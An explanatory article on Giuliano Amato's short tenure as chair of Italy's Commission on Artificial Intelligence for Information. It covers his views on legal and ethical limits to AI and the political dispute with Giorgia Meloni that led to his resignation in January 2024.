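# Giuliano Amato and Italy's commission on artificial intelligence and information

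## Who is Giuliano Amato, and what was the commission set up to do?

Giuliano Amato, born in 1938, is an Italian constitutional lawyer and politician. He was twice prime minister of Italy and later president of the Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. In October 2023 he became chair of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence for Information, a new body set up to advise the government on how AI was affecting journalism and publishing. On 4 January 2024 Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said publicly that the appointment had not been her initiative, and Amato resigned the next day, after about ten weeks in the post. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, succeeded him and signed the Commission's report that March.

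### Amato's career

Amato taught Italian and comparative constitutional law at La Sapienza university in Rome from 1975 to 1997. According to *Members' Short Bios* from EPLO, an international public law organisation, he also held a chair at the European University Institute in Florence and visiting posts at Columbia and New York University. He was prime minister from June 1992 to April 1993 and again from April 2000 to June 2001. From November 1994 to December 1997, he ran Italy's competition authority, which polices cartels and abuses of market power. He became a judge of the Constitutional Court in September 2013 and its president in January 2022. His term ended that September, thirteen months before he took up his post on the AI commission.

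Nothing on that list is technical, a point critics of the appointment stressed. But the commission's subject was largely legal. The *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, the later report of the Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione, lists problems including copyright, competition for advertising revenue, and disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive or to profit. As a former head of the competition authority and a former constitutional judge, Amato would have met versions of most of these before. That is probably why the government wanted a jurist, though this is a guess based on how well his career fit the agenda. *We need young people, not old people, to regulate AI*, a hostile nss magazine piece from the first weeks of the appointment, suggested that he was there partly to reassure professions worried about their work.

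The worry was about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. Some of that material is journalism, and a reader who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting. Italy's newspaper publishers complained to the Commission that chatbots tend to reproduce portions of their articles. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the same problem. The Italian parliament's *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, 2024) summarises the newspaper's claim as the illegal copying of millions of articles to build services that now compete with it.

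### Who created the Commission, and how

The Commission was the work of Alberto Barachini, a senator from Forza Italia, one of the parties in Meloni's coalition. Barachini was an undersecretary, which in Italy means a junior member of the government. In November 2022 Meloni had delegated to him the prime minister's functions on publishing and on government information, according to a later decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2025), the prime minister's own administration. That put him in political charge of the Department for Information and Publishing, the office within that administration that deals with the press. The news agency Adnkronos quoted him in 2024 as saying that the department he led had set up the Commission. (His first name is Alberto. Walter Ferri gave it wrongly as Alfredo in L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi*, an otherwise useful article on the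 Commission's unclear role.)

The legal act he used to set up the Commission is harder to identify. The passage introducing the Commission in its report describes it as a body set up "at" the Department, but gives no date or number for a founding decree. The parliamentary researchers' dossier also omits the act, although it cites many other laws by number.

The most likely basis for the Commission is a routine power to set up advisory bodies. On 25 November 2022, the date of Barachini's delegation, Meloni also delegated technological innovation to another undersecretary, Alessio Butti. According to a decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), Butti could set up study and advisory commissions, and working groups, in the fields she had given him. A matching clause in Barachini's delegation would have allowed him to create a body like Amato's. If that is how it happened, he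 would not have needed Meloni's signature, and her later remark may have been true in an administrative sense. This is an inference, but the Commission clearly came from the executive, not parliament.

A writer at nss magazine counted ten members, all academics and experts, none of them entrepreneurs. Benanti was an ordinary member from the start. Another member was Giusella Finocchiaro, a professor and lawyer whose firm, Studio Legale Finocchiaro, announced the commission in *AI and media*. Benanti later told parliament that the members were writing drafts on weekends.

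### What it was supposed to do

Finocchiaro's firm said the Commission would begin work on 24 October 2023. The Commission was to hear from the main interested parties in the sector, and its first goal was a report for the government. It heard from newspaper publishers first, on 7 November, and then from journalists' organisations and technology companies.

The Commission's remit was narrow. Benanti stressed this on 18 January 2024, two weeks into his time as chair, when he told the parliamentary committee that oversees the public broadcaster RAI that information and publishing were a "very vertical" and very specific sector (Commissione parlamentare vigilanza RAI, *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). When questions turned to the effects of social media platforms on society at large, he answered as an academic for a while, then said the matter probably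 went beyond the job of a body concerned only with information. He also explained in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI* that the Commission mainly studied the effects AI could have on this one industry.

The Commission could only advise. It had no power to make rules for newspapers or AI companies, and the government was free to ignore it. Members of the RAI committee seem to have been unsure about this. One senator asked whether the Commission would move on to operational work or only give general indications, and Maria Elena Boschi, an opposition deputy, asked whether it would propose legislation. Benanti had already told them that the draft was meant only to offer politicians a scenario, with the possibilities and limits that the Commission's members could see from their different fields. He then added that the report might separate what Italy could do with existing tools from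 what would need new law.

Barachini sounded more ambitious. In a statement that Ferri quoted, he said the Commission's observations on copyright could become "the basis of a legislative proposal". The two accounts are compatible, since Barachini was describing what the government might do with the advice. Ferri pointed out that the government might equally do nothing, for instance if ministers thought the experts' ideas would restrict economic growth too much.

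The timing also limited what the Commission could settle, because any Italian proposal would have to fit around the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the European Union was still finishing. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, in the middle of the Commission's hearings, but Benanti told parliament in January that his group did not yet have a draft of the text.

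Amato had no formal authority over AI in Italy, as nss magazine rightly observed. The magazine called his role as chair "probably only nominal", a matter of setting the agenda and acting as master of ceremonies. This may understate his influence, since whoever chairs a group of ten people drafting a report can usually influence what goes into it.

### The other committee

Amato never ran Italian AI policy, but it is easy to see why people thought he did, especially abroad. The Commission's full name includes the words "for Information", which people often left out. The Italian press called it the "algorithms commission". ANSA's English headline on the change of chair was *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024). In the transcript of the January hearing, parliament's staff called Benanti president of the "Committee for artificial intelligence". Even Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime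 minister, spoke of putting a constitutional lawyer "in charge of artificial intelligence".

Butti, a member of Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, held that brief in the government. Meloni had delegated technological innovation and the country's digital transformation to him, and the delegation explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence. In July 2023 an interministerial committee decided to revise Italy's strategic programme on AI for 2022–2024, and a prime ministerial decree of 13 October created a Coordination Committee of experts to help Butti with strategy. The Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome (2023), which represents Italy's regional governments, dated the committee's creation to 23 October, one day before Amato's Commission was due to start. Even if the committee dates from 13 October, the government launched two groups of AI experts within eleven days of each other.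 Parliament's staff then called Amato's Commission a *comitato*, the same Italian word the government used for Butti's committee.

Butti presented his committee to the press on 9 November. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which supplied the committee's secretariat, named all thirteen members in its announcement, *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023). The coordinator was Gianluigi Greco, a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria. The other members included an astrophysicist, the president of the national research council, a professor of strategy and marketing, and a specialist in money laundering risks. The agency mentioned AI's effects on health care, industrial automation, education and transport. The committee's job was to help write a national strategy for the whole field of AI, which the government published in July 2024.

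Benanti also sat on this committee. He had been on both bodies since before his promotion in January 2024, when he was an ordinary member of Amato's Commission, but the promotion made the overlap more noticeable. Ferri, writing soon afterwards, could not tell where it would lead. Benanti might bring the two groups to the same positions, in which case Italy hardly needed both, or he might end up improvising between two masters, like the servant in Carlo Goldoni's comedy. Ferri also saw party politics in the arrangement, because Forza Italia and Brothers of Italy were about to compete in the European elections of June 2024 and each now had an undersecretary with a panel of AI experts.

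A strategy for the whole country and a report on one industry are different jobs, and a government can reasonably commission both, so Ferri went too far in writing that the two bodies shared both their subject and their goals. The complaint about overlap is much stronger on copyright. Barachini had named the defence of copyright as one of the Commission's two main tasks, but the rules on what developers may use to train their systems are also a central question of AI policy, which was Butti's responsibility. The boundary between the two offices was therefore least clear on the issue that mattered most to publishers. When the government drafted its AI bill in 2024, the two departments had to work out their positions with each other, particularly on copyright, according to *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro* on the website Creatori di Futuro. The site is a fairly thin source, but the account fits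 how Meloni had divided the responsibilities.

The bill became Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on artificial intelligence. Article 19 settled part of the question by giving the national strategy to the office responsible for technological innovation and digital transition, meaning Butti's side of the prime minister's administration. In May 2026, Butti signed a decree re-forming the committee to update the strategy for 2026–2028, again with thirteen members and with Greco as coordinator. It took office on 18 June, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Governo*, and Benanti is again a member.

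## What has Amato said about AI, information and democracy?

Amato's fullest statement on AI is a three-page preface from May 2023, five months before he became the Commission's chair. It introduces *Intelligenza artificiale: distingue frequenter*, a short book by the Consulta Scientifica del Cortile dei Gentili (2023), a council of scholars with links to the Vatican. Amato asks which limits on AI the law should set and which only researchers can set for themselves. He does not discuss journalism or disinformation there. Since then he has talked about how citizens learn what their institutions do and about the health of democracy, but hardly ever in connection with AI.

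### The book and its authors

The Cortile dei Gentili (Courtyard of the Gentiles), a foundation started by Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, brings believers and non-believers together to discuss contested questions. Amato refers to its council as "our" council. For this book the members first agreed on a joint document, and individual authors then added chapters with their own views. The second half of the title comes from a Jesuit rule of method, which is to never deny, seldom affirm and often distinguish.

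The council approved the joint document on 28 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its members were not reacting to the chatbot. The preface and introduction came later and mention it. Benanti wrote the first chapter, a history of AI that begins with a maze-solving mechanical mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950. The Commission's first two chairs had both written for this book on AI before either took the post.

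Amato spends about half of the preface on how the council works. Its members have different ideas and cultural backgrounds, he writes, but they are willing to understand one another's reasons. He cites the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor on the need for reason to be in dialogue with religious truths. His argument about AI depends on this kind of dialogue, because he later asks people who disagree about God to agree on where science should stop.

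### Law and conscience

Amato begins his argument by assuring readers that the book contains no Luddite positions and that its authors all recognise AI's "formidable contribution" to progress in many fields. They also all accept that some limits are necessary. The law has to set some of these limits, while others can exist only in the conscience of researchers.

Amato thinks the law should separate activities in which AI may replace people altogether from those in which a human being must always make the final decision. His examples of the first are collecting precedents, in medicine as in law, and carrying out complex operations at great speed. His examples of the second are using weapons in war and convicting a defendant of a crime. He says there are plenty of reasons on both sides but does not explain them. Presumably he means that a bad search can be repeated but a death cannot be undone,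 and that somebody must be answerable for a conviction.

Amato thinks that people have already begun "playing God", a phrase he uses in English, and that conscience has to deal with this. One form is the attempt to expand human abilities without limit, which goes well beyond neutralising hereditary diseases. The other is using neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI, to give AI emotions, feelings and thoughts about the future.

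Amato calls conscience the most delicate part of the subject. Citing bishop Antonino Raspanti's chapter on Christian theology, he asks whether only believers have a reason to accept that human beings are finite. He also asks whether hubris is punished only because it breaks the laws of the gods, or because it conflicts with universal principles of human coexistence. He leaves the answers to the reader but says his own are transparent, and he plainly thinks that non-believers also have reason to accept human limits.

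Amato concludes that people can trust AI if it is steered both by society and its laws and by research and its moral code. They can then enjoy its benefits without overreacting to its smaller nuisances, such as having to tell Schubert's Unfinished Symphony from a version that a computer has partly completed. He says teachers can find out whether ChatGPT wrote a student's paper by talking to the student.

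Amato writes that none of this will take humanity into the waters where, according to "father Dante", the sea would close over us. He does not name Ulysses, but the words echo the last line of canto 26 of the *Inferno*, in which Ulysses describes his own death. Ulysses persuades his ageing crew to sail past the Pillars of Hercules, the boundary set for human travel, by telling them that they were made to pursue virtue and knowledge. Five months later a whirlwind strikes the ship and the sea closes over them. The image fits because Ulysses is after knowledge, and the joint document also describes AI as the product of a will to know, not a will to dominate. Amato places the fatal waters "further on", and he is much more worried about where some research is heading than about the chatbots of 2023.

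La Stampa, a Turin daily with a circulation of about 93,000 at the time, made Amato seem sterner than he did in the full preface. On 22 May it printed an extract titled *La scienza non giochi a fare Dio* ("Science should not play God"), which left out the passage on Luddism and AI's benefits and began with what the law must decide. In a front-page headline, the newspaper urged readers to use algorithms "only if the law says so", which Amato had not written. Another line said the law decides which uses of tools like ChatGPT are lawful, although he had mentioned ChatGPT only as a minor problem for teachers.

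### How far the law has gone

Italian law has since adopted one of Amato's two examples of decisions that must stay human. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, as quoted by Riva Crugnola (2026), "always" reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. This goes well beyond criminal convictions, since it also covers civil cases such as lease disputes. Parliament may not have taken the idea from Amato, as Riva Crugnola thinks the same "reservation of humanity" can be derived from the AI Act.

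At a committee session on 19 March 2025, Butti proposed rewording the article, and the senators steering the bill revised their amendment accordingly (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). Their text reserved decisions for magistrates and let the Ministry of Justice regulate AI used for organising court services and simplifying judicial work. Like Amato, they left the decision to a human but allowed AI to be used in the work around it.

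The distinction is difficult to apply to that surrounding work. Amato's first example of harmless replacement was collecting precedents. Palmirani (2026), writing in the legal journal Questione Giustizia, puts the classification of precedents among the uses that can hide dangers, and warns that automating operational tasks often erodes the decision itself. A judge who reads only the ten cases selected by a system still makes the final decision, but the system has narrowed the choice, and the judge may never learn what it left out. Human assistants have always done the same, as Amato could point out, but a judge can ask an assistant why a case is missing and usually get a usable answer.

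European law is also more cautious than Amato on this point. According to a guidance document in the journal Giustizia Insieme, the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular cases. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. The Act exempts some narrow preparatory tasks, so a simple search tool might not have to meet these requirements.

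Italian lawyers disagree about how much Article 15 settles. Flick, in the criminal law journal Sistema Penale, reads it as covering the judge's evaluations and decisions but not police work, where an algorithm could shape a case long before trial. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, questions whether the law can govern AI's effects on criminal trials and finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply it. The judges' governing council updated its position in July 2026, a change La Magistratura (2026) describes as a "controlled opening" to AI.

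The AI Act does nothing about weapons, Amato's other example. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The stated reasons are that national security is the member states' responsibility and that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. The exclusion may have good constitutional grounds, but it means the Act does not require a human decision in the case where Amato most obviously wanted one.

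The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and most research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. These exemptions resemble Amato's scheme, in which the law governs uses and conscience governs research, but the reasons differ. European legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation, and they did not rely on researchers' conscience to replace the law. Once a company puts a model on the market, the exemption ends and the Act's duties can apply to it.

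### Can conscience do the rest?

The council's joint document, rather than Amato's preface, explains why only conscience can stop researchers from playing God. It argues that legal rules exist to prevent certain or probable harm to individuals or to society. The harm that might come from reproducing human thought or feeling is neither certain nor definable today. Much of it would fall on future generations, whose interests lawyers call *adespoti*, or ownerless. The document concludes that the law is "largely insufficient" here.

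This is too pessimistic about the law. Italy's Law 40 of 2004, on assisted reproduction, bans experiments on human embryos and bans altering their genetic make-up except for diagnosis or treatment. Parliament did not wait for proof of harm before writing into law a distinction close to the one Amato draws between neutralising hereditary diseases and enhancing people without limit. The Constitutional Court left the ban on embryo research in place in 2016, while Amato was one of its judges.

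He may have had a practical reason for doubting parliament. He later told Fiori (2024), in *Non si può lottizzare la Corte costituzionale. Serve condivisione*, that politics had shown a "total inability" to master bioethical questions such as assisted suicide. In another interview, *Il diritto e la politica* (2024), he said that today's majorities find it particularly hard to have their say on rights in this area. Someone who had watched this from the Court might well doubt that the same parliament could legislate on artificial emotions. Amato does not make this connection himself, and it would be an argument about the politicians of one period rather than about what the law can do.

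His second form of playing God is also unclear. Software that plans a delivery route has "thoughts about the future" in a thin sense, but few people would think that building it should trouble a researcher's conscience. He probably means something closer to hope or fear. But the joint document describes self-awareness and freedom as aspects of human life that machines cannot simulate. If that is right, researchers who try to build them will fail, and the council needed to say whether the danger is the attempt, a convincing imitation, or the chance that the council is wrong about what machines can do.

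The most serious difficulty is that Amato writes of research and "its moral code" as if scientists formed a single profession, when competing companies do much of the most advanced work on AI. A researcher who refuses a project can be replaced, and a company that gives it up may see a rival finish it. Dante also suggests that restraint is difficult, since Ulysses' nine-line speech makes his crew so eager to row that he could hardly have held them back.

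The joint document provides grounds for this objection. It borrows from Pope John Paul II the idea of a "structure of sin", in which many individual actions, each morally acceptable, combine to produce an unacceptable result, such as pollution. (It also credits David Hume with Adam Ferguson's phrase about results of human action but not of human design.) The document argues that only moral and legal rules can prevent such outcomes, and that AI now follows exactly this pattern. If so, a laboratory could still do the damage even if everyone in it were conscientious.

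They also doubt that countries will agree on common rules for AI applications, because the costs and benefits of regulation differ so much between them. Ethical restraint has a similar limit, since researchers in Rome or London who hold back cannot make those who don't share their views do the same.

Amato's more recent remarks make his reliance on conscience harder to defend. Asked about Silicon Valley's "oligarchs" in a February 2026 interview (Fantozzi, 2026, *Giuliano Amato*), he agreed that the big technology companies embody a capitalism "impatient of every rule". He also credited liberal democracy, the welfare state and trade union freedoms, all of which restrained companies from outside, with softening capitalism's defects in the twentieth century. He asked what use collective bargaining could be when a multinational based in Texas dismisses workers in Puglia by email. An Italian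 code of research ethics could face the same problem.

Amato could reply that the joint document speaks of researchers' conscience "as individual persons and as a community", and insists that religious and other moral communities should help to form it. He could add that professions sometimes restrain themselves. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Most of them worked in universities, though, and the US government soon made similar rules a condition of its research funding. The example therefore supports combining conscience with some public authority.

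Amato could also point out that he never predicted conscience would succeed. He wrote only that people could trust AI if law and research both did their part. The defence is fair, but it makes his conclusion much weaker than it sounds, because citizens cannot check whether research is doing its part inside a private company.

### Information and democracy

The book's introduction contains a warning about disinformation that could be mistaken for Amato's view, but ChatGPT wrote it. Cinzia Caporale, who edited the book with Laura Palazzani and wrote the introduction, opens it with a list of AI's risks and then a list of political ones, which begins with the use of AI to spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion. She reveals only afterwards that the text came from ChatGPT, which she questioned on 3 February 2023, and that she translated the answer into Italian and polished the style.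 The warning is reasonable enough, but Caporale herself goes on to criticise such systems for giving an apparently logical form to ideas without a solid basis.

No interview about AI from Amato's ten weeks as chair has been found, although he may have given one. The La Repubblica interview that preceded his resignation was about courts and what he called "democracy at risk", according to IHU (2024), a Brazilian site that covered the affair in translation.

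Amato came closest to the Commission's subject in a talk of December 2024, almost a year after he left the Commission, published as *Corti Costituzionali e democrazie* (2025). He said that citizens have a right to be informed about what institutions do, and to understand it. Court judgments are too technical for the public to understand without explanation, he said, and journalists "very often" report them in a slanted and partial way. He therefore considered the Constitutional Court right to speak to the public directly. He argued that people who barely know a court exists will not take to the streets to defend it, as tens of thousands had done in Israel.

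The newspaper publishers had complained to the Commission about chatbots, but Amato, who was chosen to advise on the future of the press, criticised the reporting and wanted institutions to publish more themselves. The idea was not new for him. In 2023 he and Donatella Stasio published a book on the Court's place in society, which Paolanti uses in *La Corte costituzionale italiana davanti alle sfide del presente e del futuro* to discuss the Court's unprecedented opening to the outside world since 2017.

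He is just as suspicious of politicians' communications advisers. In March 2024, at a hearing for the Camera dei deputati's *Indagine sui profili critici della produzione normativa* (2024), he joked that a one-line decree should forbid politicians to hire them, so that politicians would have to talk to people instead of paying someone to tell them what people think. More seriously, he suggested reviving public funding for political parties on condition that they involve citizens in discussing common problems and possible solutions.

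Most of the hearing was about parliament. Amato complained that governments were using emergency decrees, which take effect at once, as an ordinary way of legislating. Decrees and the laws confirming them made up about half of the legislation passed between October 2022 and February 2024. He linked the weakness of the parties to more urban, individual lives and to the decline of the collective identities that parties had once built. He did not cite social media as a cause, though it would have fit his explanation.

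The same is true of his interview with Fiori (2026), *Ha vinto il no a riforme irrituali della nostra Carta*, published that March after Italians rejected a constitutional reform in a referendum. Amato said that Western politics was producing leading figures deeply estranged from democracy. One of his examples was Peter Thiel, the American technology investor, whom he criticised for his "ravings" about the Antichrist. He did not mention AI. He placed his hopes in younger voters, who had voted heavily against the reform.

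Other Italian constitutional lawyers give technology a much larger role in democracy's troubles than Amato does. Luca Antonini, who co-wrote a chapter of the 2023 book, argues in a text published by the Constitutional Court that information spread by algorithm-driven platforms cannot be equated with the work of professional journalists, the "public watchdogs" of democracy. Gustavo Zagrebelsky, like Amato a former president of the Court, told an audience in April 2026 that technology had once been a tool and that people were now "the dependent variable" (Comai 2026, *Dalle guerre alle politiche oggi l'algoritmo decide tutto. Siamo la variabile dipendente*). Amato attributes democracy's troubles to older causes: weak parties, governments that bypass parliament, inequality, and leaders who do not care for democratic rules.

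## Why was the appointment disputed, and why did Amato resign?

Amato resigned as chair because of his remarks about democracy and the courts, a subject outside the Commission's work. People had objected to his appointment in October 2023 for other reasons: he was 85, he had no technical training, and apparently nobody had told the prime minister about him.

### The reaction in October 2023

By 23 October people were posting jokes online about Amato's first day at work, and Fox News collected some of the reactions. Emma Pavanelli, an opposition deputy, said Italy was turning into a "dinosaur-ocracy". Il Tempo, a conservative Rome daily, asked why Britain had found younger and more experienced people for similar jobs. La Stampa questioned whether Amato knew what an algorithm was, and blamed the choice on "Albus Dumbledore syndrome", after the elderly headmaster in the Harry Potter books. La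 Stampa (2023) had itself published Amato's thoughts on AI that May.

Meloni was unhappy too. Agasso (2024), reporting for La Stampa after the resignation, recalled that she had not hidden her disapproval at the end of October. Fox News, relying on The Telegraph, reported that she was "irritated", that nobody had informed her, and that an undersecretary had apologised for a "communication mix-up". Fox attributed the apology to the undersecretary for technological innovation, which was Butti's post, although the Commission belonged to Barachini's department. Fox may have confused the two men, since it also wrongly placed Forza Italia in the opposition. Salvini told Il Sole 24 Ore that he shared Meloni's misgivings, according to nss magazine.

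Some foreign readers got the opposite impression from Boing Boing's *Italy appoints 85-year-old with no AI knowledge to head AI commission* (2023), which opened by saying that Meloni had appointed Amato herself.

### Were the objections fair?

The complaint about Amato's age was the weakest. The nss magazine writer argued that a man of 85 could not have a real point of view on technology, and invited readers to imagine explaining an app to their grandfather. That is a generalisation about old people, and Amato had been running the Constitutional Court until the previous year. Even Boing Boing, which was otherwise unfriendly, thought it unfair to hold his age against him. The magazine's better point was that none of the Commission's ten members was under forty. People starting careers in journalism will live with AI for much longer than the experts advising on it, and appointing a younger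 chair would not by itself have included them in the Commission.

Boing Boing itself objected that Amato had no experience of AI or computing. This was true, but his job was to chair hearings on law and publishing, and technical specialists sat on the Commission with him. According to Fox News, they included a research director at a centre for artificial intelligence and the head of the national research council's institute for networks and high-performance computing. A chair still needs to understand enough to press a witness, for instance when a company says it cannot tell which newspaper articles it used for training. Amato had been a judge, and judges face this problem whenever experts give evidence. His background was reasonable for the job, provided he listened to the specialists.

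Davide Carboni, a company founder who also taught at LUISS, a private university in Rome, made a more political charge. nss magazine quoted him as saying that the appointment showed the government saw "only the risks and not the opportunities" and wanted to slow innovation to protect the status quo. But Wired Italy, quoted by Boing Boing, described the Commission's task as evaluating both risks and opportunities, and Amato had written warmly about AI's benefits a few months earlier.

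Carboni's criticism of the government was better founded. In the statement that L'Indipendente quoted, Barachini described both of the Commission's tasks as a "defence", the second being a defence of original journalism and editorial responsibility. Those aims are legitimate, but they offered little encouragement to a publisher hoping to do something new with AI. When Meloni spoke about AI in January, she sounded far more worried about it than Amato did.

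### The interview and the press conference

Amato had voiced concern about Poland and Hungary before Meloni's government took office. In his farewell to the Constitutional Court, he warned that Poland, Romania and Hungary were not the only countries tempted to put national law above European law. He also expressed unease that Parliament's failure to decide pressing questions of rights was reviving the idea, which he had thought buried, that court rulings are a source of law equal to legislation.

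On 1 January 2024 La Repubblica published an interview in which Amato warned that Italian democracy was at risk and could follow Poland and Hungary. Agasso reported that he also spoke of "a populist right". Amato explained his reasoning more fully that October, in the interview with Fiori for the same newspaper. He said that constitutional courts protect the rights of people whom populist parties dislike, such as migrants, gay people and prisoners. A majority that resents this may decide to fight the court, and the governments of Poland and Hungary had put their courts under executive control. He insisted that Italy was far from this and that no Orbán was on the way, but he saw a revival of political cultures that could not bear anyone telling a majority "no". His tone was calmer than in January, perhaps because he had had nine months to choose his words.

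Meloni responded at a press conference on 4 January. According to La Voce di New York's *Meloni spiega i progetti del 2024* (2024), she objected that people were warning of risks to democracy merely because her side would soon name new judges to the Constitutional Court. She said the world in which the left had more rights than everyone else no longer existed. Agasso quoted her as saying she was shocked by the statements about the Court. Fiori later recalled, more bluntly, that Meloni had accused Amato of wanting only left-wing judges when it was now the right's turn.

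She then disowned the appointment. L'Indipendente quoted her as saying, "I think people know that it isn't my initiative." Anyone who had followed the news in October already knew that, but she was now expressing her dislike of an adviser openly, in front of reporters.

That day Meloni also asked whether it was normal for people in impartial posts to behave like "political militants". As ANSA's *Meloni, Degni ne rispondano Schlein e Gentiloni* (2024) shows, she was talking about Marcello Degni, a magistrate at the court that audits public spending, whose comments about the budget had caused a scandal. She did not say this of Amato, but she may well have seen him as a similar case, since he chaired a government commission and talked about democracy in danger.

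Meloni had already discussed AI in her opening statement at the same event, published in the Italian Government's *President Meloni's press conference* (2024). She promised to make it a priority of Italy's G7 presidency. She feared that AI would replace intellectual work as earlier machines had replaced physical work, leaving a labour market that needed fewer and fewer people. She told the journalists that their profession was among those at risk. Amato's Commission existed to study that risk, but she did not mention the Commission or Amato in the statement.

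### Amato's reasons

Amato responded in comments to Corriere della Sera, published on 5 January. According to Agasso, he pointed out that the Commission belonged to the prime minister's office and said that, since his appointment had turned out not to be the prime minister's initiative, he would certainly leave. "It's a pity, they are losing something," he added.

Amato's reason for resigning concerned the office rather than his feelings, although L'Indipendente attributed his departure to frustration at Meloni's criticism. The Commission could only advise, so it depended on somebody in government wanting its advice. Amato could work with a prime minister who was privately annoyed about him, and had done so since October. But once Meloni had said publicly that he was not her choice, ministers would have had an easy excuse to ignore whatever he signed. He could have pointed out that Barachini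 had appointed him and waited for Barachini to remove him, but the Commission would have spent those weeks arguing about its chair.

He also told Corriere that Meloni had misunderstood him. He said he had been discussing whether politicians accept the Court's rulings, whoever elected its members, and "absolutely" not the election of judges. He said that others in Meloni's majority had begun to question rulings, but that she never had.

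The distinction between respecting the Court's rulings and choosing its judges is real, but it is easy to see why Meloni missed it. Governments in Poland and Hungary had gained influence over their constitutional courts partly by choosing the judges, so Amato's warning that Italy might follow them sounded like a warning about appointments, even if he meant to talk only about respect for rulings. Italy's parliament elects five of the Court's fifteen judges, and Meloni's coalition was about to have its turn at filling seats.

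Meloni's version of Amato's position is harder to reconcile with what he said later. In October 2024 her coalition tried to elect Francesco Saverio Marini, one of her legal advisers, to the Constitutional Court. ANSA's *Opposition to snub vote for Constitutional Court member* (2024) reported that the opposition planned to snub the vote. Amato told Fiori that he had no objection to Marini as a candidate and that it was fine for a jurist from Meloni's side to join the Court. He objected to the attempt to elect Marini without first seeking agreement with the opposition, when the constitution requires three-fifths of the votes. Asked about Meloni's words in January, he called them "un infortunio", a mishap.

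### The friar who replaced him

Barachini named Benanti as the new chair on the day Amato resigned, and ANSA reported the appointment by 17:28. Barachini praised Benanti's "competence and balance" and said he hoped to present a first report soon to Meloni and to "our colleague" Butti. Given the timing, the praise for balance could be read as an implied contrast with Amato, though Barachini may not have intended it.

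Benanti was born in Rome in 1973 and belongs to the Third Order Regular of St Francis. He wrote his doctoral thesis in moral theology on the cyborg and the human body. He advised Pope Francis on technology. In 2018 the economic development ministry chose him as one of thirty experts to work on national strategies for AI and blockchain, according to Anagnia's *Padre Benanti, docente al Pontificio Collegio Leoniano di Anagni, nominato presidente* (2024). In October 2023 he joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI as its only Italian member. He was 35 years younger than Amato and knew the field much better, though he was a theologian, not an engineer.

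The Catholic press welcomed Benanti's appointment. Aleteia's *Franciscan friar to lead Italian government's AI commission* (2024) called him the natural choice because of his UN role. In the Pontifical Gregorian University's *Appointment Chairman IA Commision for Information* (2024), Benanti said that publishing and information were vital to a democracy, and that journalism needed "ethical guard rails" now that machines could tell stories and shape public opinion. The Italian news agency 9colonne reported that his greatest fear for 2024, a year of elections across much of the West, was that AI would be used to manipulate people.

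The sharpest criticism came from the left. Benanti is known for "algorethics", the idea of making judgements of good and evil computable so that machines can take account of them. Andrea Capocci argued in Il manifesto on 7 January that this approach did not bother the big technology companies, which Meloni did not want to fight. He wrote that talk of ethics drew attention away from the companies' economic power, for which the remedies would be taxation, privacy rules and labour law. Benanti's other work lends the argument some support. He heads the foundation that promotes the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican statement of principles that a company can sign with little harm to its business. The technology company Cisco signed it, as Creatori di Futuro reported.

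Capocci was judging Benanti by his reputation two days after Benanti started the job, and a commission on publishing was not going to rewrite tax law. But he could have added that the government had just replaced Amato, a former head of the competition authority, with an ethicist.

Members of a mailing list run by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, discussed Capocci's article the same day. Giuseppe Attardi, signing as Beppe (2024), complained in *padre Benanti sostituisce Amato alla commissione algoritmi* that Meloni used "algorethics" to mean giving ethics to algorithms, which Benanti himself writes is impossible. When Attardi told him that people were misreading him, Benanti threw up his hands and said he would have to write another book. Attardi expected little from the Commission under any chair. He wrote that every government sets up its own AI commission, and that the only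 recommendation he and his colleagues had ever got adopted was a national doctoral programme.

### Courts, coalition or AI?

The quarrel over the Constitutional Court best explains the resignation. Meloni had tolerated Amato since October, but she disowned him three days after the interview appeared. Both talked about the Court when they explained themselves.

Rivalry within the coalition explains why Amato was so easy to disown. Barachini, a Forza Italia undersecretary, had chosen him, apparently without telling Meloni. The Telegraph, as relayed by Fox News, described relations between their parties as strained after a scandal about Meloni's partner, a presenter at the Berlusconi family's television company. On 4 January Meloni called her relationship with her allies "excellent", according to L'Unione Sarda's *Italy's 2024, Giorgia Meloni's press conference live* (2024), but this is weak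 evidence because any prime minister would say so in an election year. There is stronger evidence that rivalry was not the main cause. Barachini kept his post and the Commission, and picked the new chair, Benanti, within hours. If Meloni had been trying to take something from Forza Italia, she got very little. Benanti's seat on Butti's committee may have made him easier for Meloni's party to accept, though nobody involved has said so.

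There is no sign that Amato and Meloni fell out over AI. She feared it more than he did, particularly for its effect on jobs, but neither of them raised this in January. Benanti's views were close to Amato's. In an interview on 3 January, quoted by another member of the Nexa list, Benanti used the English judge Lord Moulton's definition of ethics as everything the law cannot demand, and said that AI needed a cushion of ethics in this sense. Amato's preface had relied on conscience in much the same way. Benanti had contributed to the same book, and a government that wanted a different approach to AI would probably not have chosen him.

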